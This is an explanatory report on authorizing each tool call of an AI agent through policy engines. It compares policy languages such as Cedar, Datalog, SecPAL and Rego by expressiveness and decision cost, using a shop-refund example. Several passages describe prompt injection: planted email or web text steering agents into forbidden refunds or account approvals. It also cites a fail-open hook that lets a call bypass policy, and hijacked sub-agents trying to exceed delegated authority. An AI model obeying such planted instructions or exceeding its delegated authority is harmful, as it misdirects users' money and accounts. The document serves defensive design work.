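# Authorizing every action of an AI agent: policy languages that can be decided quickly, and how fast they must be

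## Checking every action of an agent: the parts and the terms

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by having a large language model choose each step. The model only produces text, so the agent does everything else through tools, which are ordinary functions and services such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment system. To use a tool, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments. Authorization is the decision whether to allow a tool call. Many designers now assign this decision to a policy engine instead of the model. A policy engine is a separate program that checks each call against a set of written rules and allows or denies it before it takes effect.

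The separation is needed because a language model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page or an email in one stream, so a sentence planted in the email can steer the model as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a sandboxed test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, suited to high-volume work, attempted the forbidden call in 60% of trials on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 19%, with wide differences among them. These figures count attempts, not completed thefts, but both rates are too high for a model that controls a payment tool.

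### One refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose an online shop runs a supervisor agent for customer service. Until 18:00, the shop lets it refund up to $500 at a time on orders from the EU. At 14:00 a customer in Lyon writes about a damaged lamp, order 4471. The supervisor passes the case to a sub-agent, together with the right to refund up to $50 on that one order for ten minutes.

| Condition | Supervisor agent | Sub-agent |
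|---|---|---|
| Tool | issue_refund | issue_refund |
| Orders | any EU order | order 4471 only |
| Amount per refund | up to $500 | up to $50 |
| Valid until | 18:00 | 14:10 |

The sub-agent reads the customer's email and looks up the order, and its model emits a call to issue_refund with order 4471, an amount of $35 and the customer's card as the destination. No money has moved yet. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "the model proposes" the call, and the surrounding system still has to authorize it.

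The call next reaches the enforcement point, the place every tool call must pass. Code at that point holds the call back and describes it to the policy engine. In a system that Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, built and tested, the description names the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and a few counters of recent calls. (Much of the literature calls the engine a policy decision point and the gate a policy enforcement point.)

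The engine then tests these values against the rules, and small details of the test matter. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's engine for tool calls, requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling and denies everything else, including any call that causes an error. An earlier prototype used a naive comparison that let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a test for "more than the ceiling" never rejects it.

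If the answer is allow, the enforcement point forwards the call and the payment service refunds $35. If the answer is deny, the payment service never receives the call. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for autonomous agents, returns the denial to the agent, which can then try something the rules permit. Some designs add a third answer. The engine described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) can send a lawful but consequential action to a human for review.

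| Part | Information it has | What its correct working depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the conversation, including the customer's email | nothing: the design assumes that an attacker may control its output |
| Enforcement point | the call and the caller's credential | no other route leads to the tool |
| Policy engine | the rules, the description of the call, the time | the rules match the shop's wishes, and the description matches the call |
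| Payment service | the forwarded call and its own records | only the enforcement point can reach it |

The enforcement point can sit in several places. Shaw's system has four: a wrapper inside the agent's own process, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. The wrapper has every argument but no network destination, while the proxy has the destination but no definition of the tool. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model generally has more context about the task but weaker control over what finally happens than a check close to the resource. For example, a gateway beside the payment service can verify the $35 amount and the order number, but it has no record of the email that prompted the refund.

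Shaw's tests also found a failure that neither the rules nor the engine could have prevented. When an argument was a whole number of 2<sup>53</sup> or more, the hook failed to convert it and never queried the engine. In a session set to fail closed, meaning that a missing answer counts as a denial, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. In a session set to fail open, nothing stopped the call, so an agent could escape the policy by including one very large integer.

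### Why each call and not each session

Agents commonly hold credentials that stay valid for a whole session, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao observe in *AGENTCAP* (2026). A user approves access to a mailbox or a payment account once, and all the agent's later actions there rely on that approval. Surapani and colleagues consider this weaker than the consent screen of an ordinary app, because nobody knows which calls the agent will make when the user consents. The agent chooses them as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

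A list of permitted tools is not enough, because the harm usually comes from a call's arguments. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between which tools an agent has and whether it may make a particular call with particular values. Three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, control which tools an agent has. In their public code, none of them checks the values against a policy by default before the call runs. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal path executed it against a mock shop. ScopeGate denied the same call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list. Developers can add such a check to any of the three toolkits.

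The principle behind the missing check is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder named in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They also wanted designers to be suspicious of proposals to speed up checks by remembering earlier answers, because a remembered answer goes out of date when authority changes. For example, an "allow" remembered from 17:59 is wrong for the supervisor agent at 18:01.

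Conditions other than time also change. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a valid credential does not show that an action is still authorized. Someone may have revoked the grant, or another agent may already have used up a shared allowance. Nothing in the refund table, for example, stops the sub-agent from issuing ten $50 refunds on the same order before 14:10. Preventing this requires a record of earlier calls.

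*Sapien* checks every call against a policy that it generates once per task, before the agent starts work. A language model writes the rules from the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. Mellafe Zuvic would forbid this, and requires that no part of a policy come from any model's output, even offline, because text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. *Sapien* removes the most direct route for such an attack by generating the policy before the agent has read anything from outside. The model could still misread the task and write a rule that is too permissive.

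### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

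Every check in this story worked as designed. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and permits its use. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing file could not choose it as the output file.

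Prompt injection causes the same problem, with an email in place of the file name. If the supervisor had lent the sub-agent its own credential, the customer's email could contain a planted request for $480 on another EU order, payable to a new card. If the sub-agent's model complied, the call would pass, because the credential is genuine, the amount is under $500, the order is from the EU and it is not yet 18:00. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes this situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." With the narrower right from the table, the same call would fail on both the order and the amount.

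In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured the effect of such a check on browser agents working in a user's signed-in session. A two-sentence note on a web page could lead an agent to approve a stranger's access to the user's account. Hossen then had the service accept only requests that matched what the user's task had named, which was fixed before the agent started. The agents were as easy to steer as before and still sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one and let through the requests that the task did name.

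The check limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it can't prevent misuse within that limit. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells an authorization product, accordingly require that an agent be unable to exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker fully controls its output. An email that persuades the sub-agent to issue an undeserved $50 refund on order 4471 will still succeed. The sub-agent may even send the money to the wrong card, because the table contains no rule about destinations. This explains the interest in delegating only the authority a task needs, and in rules detailed enough to describe that authority.

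### Terms for authority and for cost

A principal is the user, agent or service on whose authority a request is made. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability. The shop, the supervisor and the sub-agent are three principals. If a log records only the shop's account, a reader cannot tell from it which agent issued a refund.

A policy is the set of written rules that determine which requests are allowed. Policies are harder to write correctly than they look. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the policy language that Amazon's cloud uses for agents, has a similar refund example. The requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it is `amount < 500`, so an engine that follows the rule perfectly will refuse a refund of exactly $500.

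A capability token is a signed credential that states what its holder may do. Each token in *AGENTCAP* specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the declared purpose, the session, an expiry time and the number of calls permitted. Anyone with the right public key can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, but the gateway must still look up whether the token has been revoked and how many calls remain. A token protects only the limits written into it. If the shop's software encoded the sub-agent's right as "may issue refunds", the token's signature would be valid even though the $50 limit was missing.

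Attenuation means handing on authority that is equal to or narrower than one's own. If *P* is the set of requests the parent may make and *C* the set the child may make, then *C* ⊆ *P*. *AGENTCAP* enforces this by checking that the child's token has the same action and resource as the parent's, no more calls, no later expiry, and strictly fewer further hand-offs. A program can make these comparisons almost instantly, but they would reject the refund hand-off, which narrows the resource from "EU orders" to "order 4471". Accepting it requires a fact confirming that order 4471 is from the EU and a language that can express the narrowing.

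Checking an agent's actions involves two kinds of question, and the computation they need can differ greatly. Evaluation decides one request, such as whether this agent may refund $35 on order 4471 at 14:06. The engine puts the values into the rules and computes the answer. Containment compares whole policies to determine whether the sub-agent's policy allows anything that the supervisor's does not. The comparison covers every possible order, amount and moment. A hand-off made at 17:55 for ten minutes fails because it would let the sub-agent issue refunds until 18:05, after the supervisor's own permission ends.

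A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. It is tractable if the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, so that doubling the number of rules multiplies the time by no more than some fixed factor. With exponential growth, each added rule may double the time. Zhou and Zhang note that a program can check whether an implementation stays within the approved policy when both are written in a decidable language. Their example is Datalog, a logic language of if-then rules over finite facts. They also require an accurate description of each tool's effects, which has to be provided whichever language is used.

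The median is the time within which half of all checks finish, and the p99 is the time within which 99% finish. Shaw's medians, for example, ranged from 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds on a laptop. The p99 matters for agents because they make many calls in a row. If slow checks occur at random, a task of 100 calls has a 63% chance of including at least one check slower than the p99.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

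Checking every call this way raises two questions. The first is which policy languages can express rules like those in the refund table and still be decided quickly when one agent delegates narrower authority to another. The second is how long each check can take before it delays the work.

Complexity theory establishes how the time needed for a decision grows in the worst case, for policies of any size. It gives no figure in milliseconds, and real policies may never come near the worst case. A computer-checked proof can establish that an engine follows its language's definition on every possible request, but not that the shop meant to write `< 500`.

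Laboratory tests measure how many milliseconds a check takes on one machine with one set of policies, often without the network or competing traffic of a real deployment. Experiments with working agents show whether the checks stop attacks and whether the agents still finish their tasks, but a report that no attacks succeeded covers only the attacks the researchers tried. Figures from production services are the most useful for setting a time budget because they reflect real load. However, the operators choose what to publish, and most of the traffic comes from ordinary software rather than agents.

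## The theoretical cost of deciding one request

The worst-case cost of checking a policy depends on the policy's language and on the question being asked, such as evaluation, containment, or whether a right can ever leak to someone who should not have it. The best-known impossibility result in access control is about leaks, but it is easy to mistake for a result about evaluation.

### Evaluation, containment and leaks

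Evaluation decides one request, while containment compares two policies across every possible request. Agents can pass on rights and create new agents, so the shop may also want to answer the leak question, which is whether any sequence of these steps could let an outsider issue refunds.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalized the leak question. It models access rights as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the rights the subject has over the object. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that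 did not contain it. Any useful system leaks rights in this sense, so an analyst first removes the trusted subjects from the table and then checks whether the right can still leak.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide whether a right can leak for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. Each subject holds a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and one subject also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. Each machine step becomes a command, which creates a new subject when the machine moves onto unused tape. The right for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state,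 and no procedure can determine for every machine whether it will.

The undecidability result covers systems in general, and narrower classes can be easier. If no command can create subjects or objects, the question is decidable but probably takes exponential time. Banning the deletion of rights and the destruction of subjects still leaves it undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that in 1976, the same year as the general result, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the question can be decided in time linear in the system's size.

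A single check is still easy. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that checking whether a subject has a right now takes only a look at the relevant cell. The undecidable question is about all the tables that the commands could ever produce. When the sub-agent's call arrives at 14:06, the engine needs only the grants that exist at that moment.

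A shop whose agents create further agents faces the leak question, because the proof relies on creating subjects and granting rights. The shop can avoid the question by requiring a containment check at every hand-off. If no child can do more than its parent, no chain of hand-offs can end with more authority than it started with. But checking containment can be far harder than evaluating a policy. Datalog evaluation always terminates, but no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary Datalog programs are equivalent (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*).

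The rest of this section concerns evaluation alone, starting with the least expressive languages.

### Comparisons and set membership

The simplest policy languages only compare values and look them up in lists. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes one for agents, the Open Agent Passport (OAP), which a company that Uchibeke founded develops and operates. Each agent has a passport, a signed credential that lists its capabilities and limits. Each kind of action has a policy pack, a short list of conditions that lead to denial. The first two conditions below come from Uchibeke's sample pack for refunds, and the third adapts it to the shop:

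```
amount > limits.max_per_tx          deny: limit exceeded
currency NOT IN limits.supported    deny: currency unsupported
order NOT IN limits.orders          deny: order not covered
```

The engine first checks that the passport is active and that it lists the refund capability. It then finds the matching pack, checks that the agent's identity has been verified to the level the pack requires, and tests the conditions for denial in turn. The $35 refund is within the limits of $50, US dollars and order 4471, so it meets none of the three conditions and the engine allows it. If the passport were suspended or the pack missing, the engine would deny the call.

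A pack with *n* rules needs at most *n* tests, and Uchibeke puts the typical number at three to eight. The language has no loops or recursion, so evaluation always ends. A policy written in a simple language can still be wrong. The sample pack sets no lower limit on the amount, so a refund of −$35 would pass.

Uchibeke gives an example of a rule that OAP cannot currently express. The rule would allow a payment only if the caller's manager has approved it, the money stays within one jurisdiction, and the sum is smaller than the average over the past 30 days. Each part depends on records outside the call and the passport. The shop's software could look up these facts and add them to the call as extra values. The software would have to do this itself, because a hijacked model could fill in "approved" without the manager's approval.

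### Cedar

Cedar can read such records directly. Amazon Web Services developed it and released it as open source, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) accepted it as an early-stage project in October 2025, according to CNCF's *Cedar*. A Cedar policy has an effect, which is either `permit` or `forbid`, a scope, which names the principal, the action and the resource, and optional conditions, which follow `when` or `unless` and test further details.

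The refund table becomes two permits. A third policy fills the gap that the table left open, by forbidding refunds to any card other than the one that paid for the order:

```
// Supervisor policy
permit (
  principal == Agent::"supervisor",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource in Region::"EU"
)
when { 0 < context.cents && context.cents <= 50000
       && context.time < 1800 };

// Sub-agent policy
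permit (
  principal == Agent::"sub-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Order::"4471"
)
when { 0 < context.cents && context.cents <= 5000
       && context.time < 1410 };

// Card policy
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless { context.card == resource.card };
```

The number 1410 stands for 14:10. A deployed policy would also need the date, or the sub-agent's permission would become valid again the next morning. The `context` holds details of this call, while `resource.card` comes from the shop's own record of the order. `in` tests membership in a hierarchy, where order 4471 is under the region EU.

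Suppose the sub-agent requests a refund of 3,500 cents on order 4471 at 14:06, to the card on record. Cedar decides the request in four steps.

1. It selects the policies that could apply. Cedar can index each policy by the principal and resource in its scope, with "any" for a part left open. For this request it looks up six pairs: the sub-agent or "any", combined with order 4471, the EU or "any". It finds the sub-agent policy and the card policy. The supervisor policy is indexed under a different principal, so Cedar skips it.
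2. It evaluates the sub-agent policy. The amount is between 0 and 5,000 cents and 1406 is less than 1410, so the request satisfies the policy.
3. It evaluates the card policy. The two cards match, so the `unless` exception applies and the request does not satisfy the `forbid`.
4. It combines the results. The request satisfies at least one permit and no forbid, so the answer is allow.

If the sub-agent follows a planted email and tries to send the $35 to another card, the request satisfies both the sub-agent policy and the card policy. Cedar denies it because a satisfied forbid always overrides a permit. If the sub-agent instead requests $480 on order 5120, to the card on that order, the request satisfies neither a forbid nor a permit. Cedar denies this too, because it denies by default. The order in which the engine evaluates the policies never changes the decision.

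The selection in the first step is called policy slicing. If the shop had 10,000 sub-agents, each with a permit for its own order, Cedar would still evaluate only two policies for this call. Cutler and colleagues proved that slicing never skips a policy that the request could satisfy. It works best when there are many policies but each principal and resource belongs to few groups, since the number of pairs to look up grows with the number of groups. Slicing cannot skip a policy with an open scope, such as the card policy, so every slice includes it.

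An error can stop a forbid policy from working in Cedar. In Cutler and colleagues' algorithm, only policies that evaluate to true count towards the decision, and reading a missing attribute causes an error. If the record of order 4471 had no card, the card policy would cause an error and be ignored, and the sub-agent policy would then allow a refund to any card. Cedar's optional validator can catch this before deployment. It checks the policies against a description of the shop's data and rejects any policy that reads an optional attribute without first testing that it exists. This works only if the real data match the description.

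According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, Cedar has no loops so that decision time is bounded. Evaluation commonly takes time proportional to the size of the input, O(*n*), and at worst O(*n*<sup>2</sup>). The quadratic cases come from set operations, such as testing whether one list contains every element of another. Checking membership in the hierarchy is fast because the engine receives each entity with all its ancestors, although another program has to compute those ancestors beforehand.

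An attacker who controls the model's output can deliberately trigger the worst case. If a policy compares a list in the call with a list in the shop's records, and both have 10,000 entries, a simple implementation may make 100 million comparisons. Limiting the size of a call's arguments removes this risk.

Cedar can test whether a value is in a set, but it cannot search a set for an element that meets a condition. Suppose managers can approve refunds on an order, and each approval has a maximum amount. Cedar has no general way to express the rule "allow the refund if some approval covers at least this amount", because the engine would need to check the approvals one by one. The shop's software would have to find the largest approval first and supply it as a single number.

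### Relationship graphs

Some permissions depend mainly on how people and things are connected. Zanzibar, the system that Google uses to manage permissions for its cloud products, stores connections of the form "this user is an owner of that folder". OpenFGA is an open-source system built on the same model. A short schema defines how one relationship follows from others:

```
type region
  relations
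    define refunder: [agent]

type order
  relations
    define located_in: [region]
    define refunder: [agent] or refunder from located_in
```

The last line makes an agent a refunder of an order if someone granted it that role on the order directly, or if it is a refunder of the region where the order is located. The stored data contain three connections: the supervisor is a refunder of the EU, order 4471 is located in the EU, and the sub-agent is a refunder of order 4471.

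To evaluate a request, the engine searches for a path between the requester and the resource. It finds the sub-agent's direct connection to order 4471 immediately. The supervisor has no direct connection to the order, so the engine follows `located_in` from the order to the EU and finds the supervisor's grant there. A sub-agent with no grant on order 5120 or its region has no path to it, so the engine refuses the request.

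Cutler and colleagues rate evaluation in Zanzibar as linear. In their experiments with OpenFGA, evaluation time grew roughly linearly with the number of connections in the relevant relationships. They gave a worse rating to Cedar, a competing language, even though most of them worked on it at Amazon.

A pure relationship graph cannot represent the $50 limit, because the amount is a property of the call and not a connection between two stored things. It also cannot enforce the 14:10 expiry unless a program deletes the connection then. Some implementations therefore let developers attach conditions to connections.

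### Datalog

Datalog can derive the sub-agent's grant from the hand-off that created it, whereas Cedar and the graph can only record that the sub-agent holds the grant. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. In a rule, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capitalized words are variables.

```
% Region rule
may_refund(A, O, Max, End) :-
    region_grant(A, R, Max, End), order_in(O, R).

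% Hand-off rule
may_refund(B, O, Max, End) :-
    handoff(A, B, O, Max, End),
    may_refund(A, O, ParentMax, ParentEnd),
    Max <= ParentMax, End <= ParentEnd.

% Request rule
allow(A, O) :-
    request(A, O, Cents, Time), may_refund(A, O, Max, End),
    0 < Cents, Cents <= Max, Time < End.
```

The shop's data and the sub-agent's request provide four facts:

```
region_grant(supervisor, eu, 50000, 1800).
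order_in(4471, eu).
handoff(supervisor, subagent, 4471, 5000, 1410).
request(subagent, 4471, 3500, 1406).
```

One way to evaluate the program is to apply the rules in rounds until they produce nothing new.

1. The region rule combines the supervisor's grant with the location of the order and derives `may_refund(supervisor, 4471, 50000, 1800)`.
2. The hand-off rule finds that the supervisor holds this right, that 5000 is at most 50000 and that 1410 is at most 1800. It derives `may_refund(subagent, 4471, 5000, 1410)`.
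3. The request rule finds that 3500 is between 0 and 5000 and that 1406 is less than 1410. It derives `allow(subagent, 4471)`.
4. No rule produces anything new, so evaluation stops. The engine finds the `allow` fact and permits the call.

The hand-off rule is recursive because `may_refund` appears in both its conclusion and its conditions. The same rule therefore covers a chain of sub-agents of any length. If a hijacked sub-agent that may refund only $50 tries to hand on permission to refund $500, the comparison fails and the hand-off has no effect.

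Evaluation always ends because the rules never create new values: every value in a derived fact comes from the original facts or the rules. If these contain *c* different values, there can be at most *c*<sup>4</sup> `may_refund` facts, since each has four parts. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the number of rounds is limited too. Plain Datalog has no comparisons such as `<=`, but evaluation still ends with them here because every variable has a value by the time the engine compares it.

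When the set of rules is fixed, this reasoning gives a bound that is polynomial in the number of facts. Researchers call complexity measured this way data complexity. Becker, Fournet and Gordon write in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* that it is the usual measure for policy languages because facts typically outnumber rules by several orders of magnitude. A shop, for example, may have a dozen rules and a million orders.

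The bound fails if the rules can grow as well. Suppose a rule accepts a new agent if three existing agents vouch for it and for one another. With 100 agents, a naive search tries 100<sup>3</sup>, or one million, combinations. If the rule required ten existing agents, the search would try 100<sup>10</sup> combinations, because each added variable multiplies the number by 100. The worst-case time is therefore exponential in the size of the rules. This matters if a language model writes new rules for every task, as in *Sapien*. A designer who used Datalog this way would need to limit the number of variables in a rule.

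A polynomial bound also doesn't guarantee speed. According to *Security Policy Languages and Enforcement*, a paper on Datalog-based policy systems, simple Datalog interpreters are easy to write but perform poorly, especially on recursive rules.

Datalog in this basic form cannot express "allow the refund unless someone has revoked the grant". Adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so recording a revocation cannot cancel an `allow`. Many systems add a restricted form of "not" to handle such rules. Halpern and Weissman instead used a fragment of first-order logic that can state both permissions and prohibitions. Answering a question such as "May Alice access the file?" in this fragment takes low-order polynomial time, and almost linear time in some cases. However, according to Becker and colleagues, the language restricts recursion and cannot easily express delegation.

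### Authorization languages built on Datalog

A Datalog fact doesn't record who added it, which is a problem for the refund program once several parties are involved. Anyone able to add a `handoff` fact could claim that the supervisor had made it. Several authorization languages extended Datalog to meet this and other needs, and each had to restrict its additions so that evaluation would still end.

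| Language | Main addition | Restriction that keeps evaluation decidable |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | statements with an author, through the relation "says" | no functions, so rules create no new values |
| RT | roles whose membership can depend on roles that others control | in the version with comparisons, each comparison may involve only one variable |
| Cassandra | a choice of types of comparison | only types in which, roughly, finitely many answers cover everything the rules can derive |
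| SecPAL | explicit delegation, with a wide choice of comparisons | every variable has a value before the engine compares it, and "not" appears only in the final query |
| DKAL | functions and nested quotation | variables stand only for things whose existence the rule's owner knows of |

Binder is Datalog with separate contexts and "says", according to the documentation of Soutei, a later authorization system. In Binder, the hand-off rule could require that the supervisor itself "says" it passed on the right, and the engine could verify this with a digital signature.

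Comparisons were harder to add. Becker and colleagues explain that two kinds of comparison may each be easy to process alone, while a language that mixes them is intractable or even undecidable. RT safely restricts each comparison to one variable, but this excludes useful rules. For example, RT cannot express that someone who may read a folder may let others read any file inside it, because that rule compares two unknowns, the file and the folder.

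Becker and colleagues designed SecPAL around the observation that, in real policies, the variables nearly always have values by the time a comparison is needed. SecPAL therefore restricts how an author writes a rule and leaves the choice of comparisons open. The engine must be able to test each comparison in polynomial time once the values are known. In SecPAL's style, the shop could write:

```
Shop says Supervisor can say0 x may refund order up to amount
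    if amount <= 50
```

The 0 in `say0` means the supervisor may grant this right but may not let others grant it. Even a simple rule such as "Everyone can read this file" is not valid in SecPAL, because "everyone" has no definite list of values. The rule's author has to add a condition such as "if x is a user".

SecPAL's engine works backwards from the request instead of deriving every possible fact in rounds, because each request may bring its own signed statements. It keeps a table of the questions it has already started on to avoid looping. Becker and colleagues proved that this procedure always ends, gives correct and complete answers, and runs in time polynomial in the number of plain facts.

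Gurevich and Neeman's *DKAL* lets principals quote one another. In one of its examples, a server checks signatures and reports that a company said Chris is its employee. The server confirms only that the company said this, and the recipient decides whether to trust the company. Quotations can nest without limit, so DKAL needs its restriction on variables to keep evaluation finite.

Gurevich and Neeman also found that a policy engine can reveal secrets through its answers. In their SecPAL example, a receptionist who controls a parking space adds a rule that any secret agent may park there. The receptionist then asks who may park there and receives a list of the secret agents. DKAL prevents this by addressing each statement to particular recipients. An engine that accepts rules from the agents it controls needs similar protection.

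Gurevich and Neeman's bound on evaluation time is a polynomial in *L*<sup>δ+1+w</sup>, where *L* is the combined length of the policy and the query, δ is the greatest depth of nested quotation and *w* is the largest number of variables in any one rule or query. The hand-off rule has seven variables and no quotation, which would make the exponent 8, so doubling *L* would multiply *L*<sup>8</sup> by 256. This is an upper limit, and they expect typical cases to be very different.

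### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source policy engine. It draws on Datalog, but adds arithmetic, text processing, negation and free search through structured data. This makes it possible to write the rule about approvals that Cedar could not express:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.cents > 0
    some approval in data.approvals
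    approval.order == input.order
    approval.max_cents >= input.cents
}
```

To evaluate the rule, OPA tests the tool and the amount, then goes through the approvals until one satisfies both remaining lines. If none does, `allow` keeps its default value of false. The policy author has to write that default, because Rego has no built-in notion of allowing or denying. An author who wants prohibitions to override permissions has to program that too.

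With one search, the work grows in proportion to the number of approvals. A second search inside the first multiplies the work by the number of items it covers, as added variables do in Datalog. Rego can also create new values, so even short policies can require a lot of work. For example, thirty rules that each join the previous rule's text to itself turn one character into about a billion.

Cutler and colleagues therefore rate Rego's worst-case running time as exponential, though they expect typical authorization policies to take polynomial time. They also warn that small changes to a policy can affect its speed in surprising ways. OPA's documentation recommends staying within a "linear fragment" of the language, but Cutler and colleagues say it does not define the fragment precisely.

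Rego lacks Datalog's support for recursive rules. OPA rejects rules that refer to themselves, so the hand-off rule cannot be copied into it directly. For simple chains, such as membership in a group within a group, Cutler and colleagues used a library function that finds everything reachable in a graph. That function does not cover a rule such as "accept a new agent once three accepted agents have vouched for it". Each acceptance can make others possible, so the engine has to repeat the rule until nothing changes. SecPAL and Datalog with comparisons can both express this rule.

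### General programs

A shop could also write its policy as an ordinary program, for example in Python. Such a program can compute anything a computer can, but no procedure can determine, for every program and request, whether the evaluation will finish. The usual remedy is to deny the request if the program exceeds a time limit. The engine then always returns a decision, but it may deny a legitimate refund because the program was slow.

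A policy language can also lose the guarantee of termination by accident. Becker and colleagues report a proof that the evaluation algorithm of XrML, a language for digital media licences, may run forever on some inputs.

Some useful rules are undecidable. For example, no program can correctly apply the rule "let the coding agent run this script only if no input could ever make it delete customer records" to every script. An enforcement point can instead check each deletion when the script attempts it, which requires only an ordinary evaluation.

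### Expressiveness and cost compared

The costs below leave out the time needed to fetch data or reach the engine over a network.

| Language family | Can express | Useful rule it cannot express directly | Cost of evaluating one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and sets (OAP) | limits and lists of permitted values | the caller's manager has approved, and the amount is below the 30-day average | linear in the number of rules |
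| Cedar | limits, attributes, groups and prohibitions | some approval covers at least this amount | usually linear, quadratic at worst |
| Relationship graphs (Zanzibar, OpenFGA) | permissions that follow from chains of connections | refunds of at most $50 | roughly linear in the connections involved |
| Datalog with comparisons | recursive rules, including limits on every hand-off in a chain | allow unless someone has revoked the grant | polynomial in the facts for fixed rules, exponential if the rules also grow |
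| Rego | search, arithmetic, text and negation | accept an agent once three accepted agents have vouched for it | typically polynomial, exponential at worst |
| General programs | anything computable | run a script only if it could never delete customer records | no bound, and evaluation may never end |

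## Passing on narrower authority

When the supervisor gives the sub-agent the right to refund up to $50 on order 4471, the shop needs a guarantee that this right doesn't exceed the supervisor's own. One way is for the supervisor to pass on its existing permission with extra conditions attached, so the engine only has to test all the conditions at every call. The other way is for the supervisor to write a new policy for the sub-agent, and the engine must then prove that the new policy allows nothing the old one forbids. This proof, called a containment test, may take a few comparisons or may be impossible, depending on the policy language.

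### Adding conditions

Let *P*(*r*) be true if the original policy allows request *r*. Each holder who hands the authority on may add a condition, and the engine allows a request only if it satisfies the policy and every condition so far:

allowed(*r*) = *P*(*r*) and *c*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) and … and *c*<sub>n</sub>(*r*)

Adding a condition, whatever it is, can turn an "allow" into a "deny" but never the reverse, because a request that fails an existing condition still fails it. If a hijacked sub-agent adds "up to $5,000", the limits of $500 and $50 still apply and the addition has no effect. The engine never compares two policies, so the conditions can be in any language it can evaluate, and the time for a check is the sum of the times for its conditions.

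A ten-minute hand-off at 17:55 works here. The engine tests both "before 18:00" and "before 18:05", so the sub-agent's right ends at 18:00. Narrowing "EU orders" to "order 4471" is just as easy, because the engine looks up the order's region when a call arrives.

However, the sub-agent must not be able to delete the conditions it received, which cryptography ensures. The policy language must ensure that a new condition does not change whether the earlier ones hold.

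### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues introduced the macaroon in 2014. Madden (2024), in *Introduction to Macaroons*, approaches it through the web login cookie, which can carry readable text and a tag that reveals any alteration. A keyed hash (HMAC) produces the tag from a secret key and the text. Without the key nobody can compute the right tag, and nobody can work back from the tag to the key. A macaroon uses each tag as the key for the next one:

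```
T0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 77")
T1 = HMAC(T0, "tool = issue_refund")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "region = EU")
T3 = HMAC(T2, "0 < cents <= 50000")
T4 = HMAC(T3, "time < 18:00")        supervisor's tag
T5 = HMAC(T4, "order = 4471")
T6 = HMAC(T5, "cents <= 5000")
T7 = HMAC(T6, "time < 14:10")        sub-agent's tag
```

The shop's enforcement point keeps the key K. The refund then goes through as follows.

1. The shop gives the supervisor the first five texts and the tag T4, but not K or the earlier tags.
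2. The supervisor appends three conditions, computes T7, and sends the sub-agent all eight texts with T7 alone.
3. The sub-agent attaches this token to its call for $35 on order 4471 at 14:06.
4. The enforcement point recomputes the chain from K. If the result equals T7, nobody has changed or removed a text.
5. It tests the seven conditions against the call and the shop's record of the order. All seven hold, so it allows the refund.

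To get a planted $480 refund through, the sub-agent would have to drop the last three conditions. Dropping them requires T4, which the sub-agent never received and cannot compute from T7.

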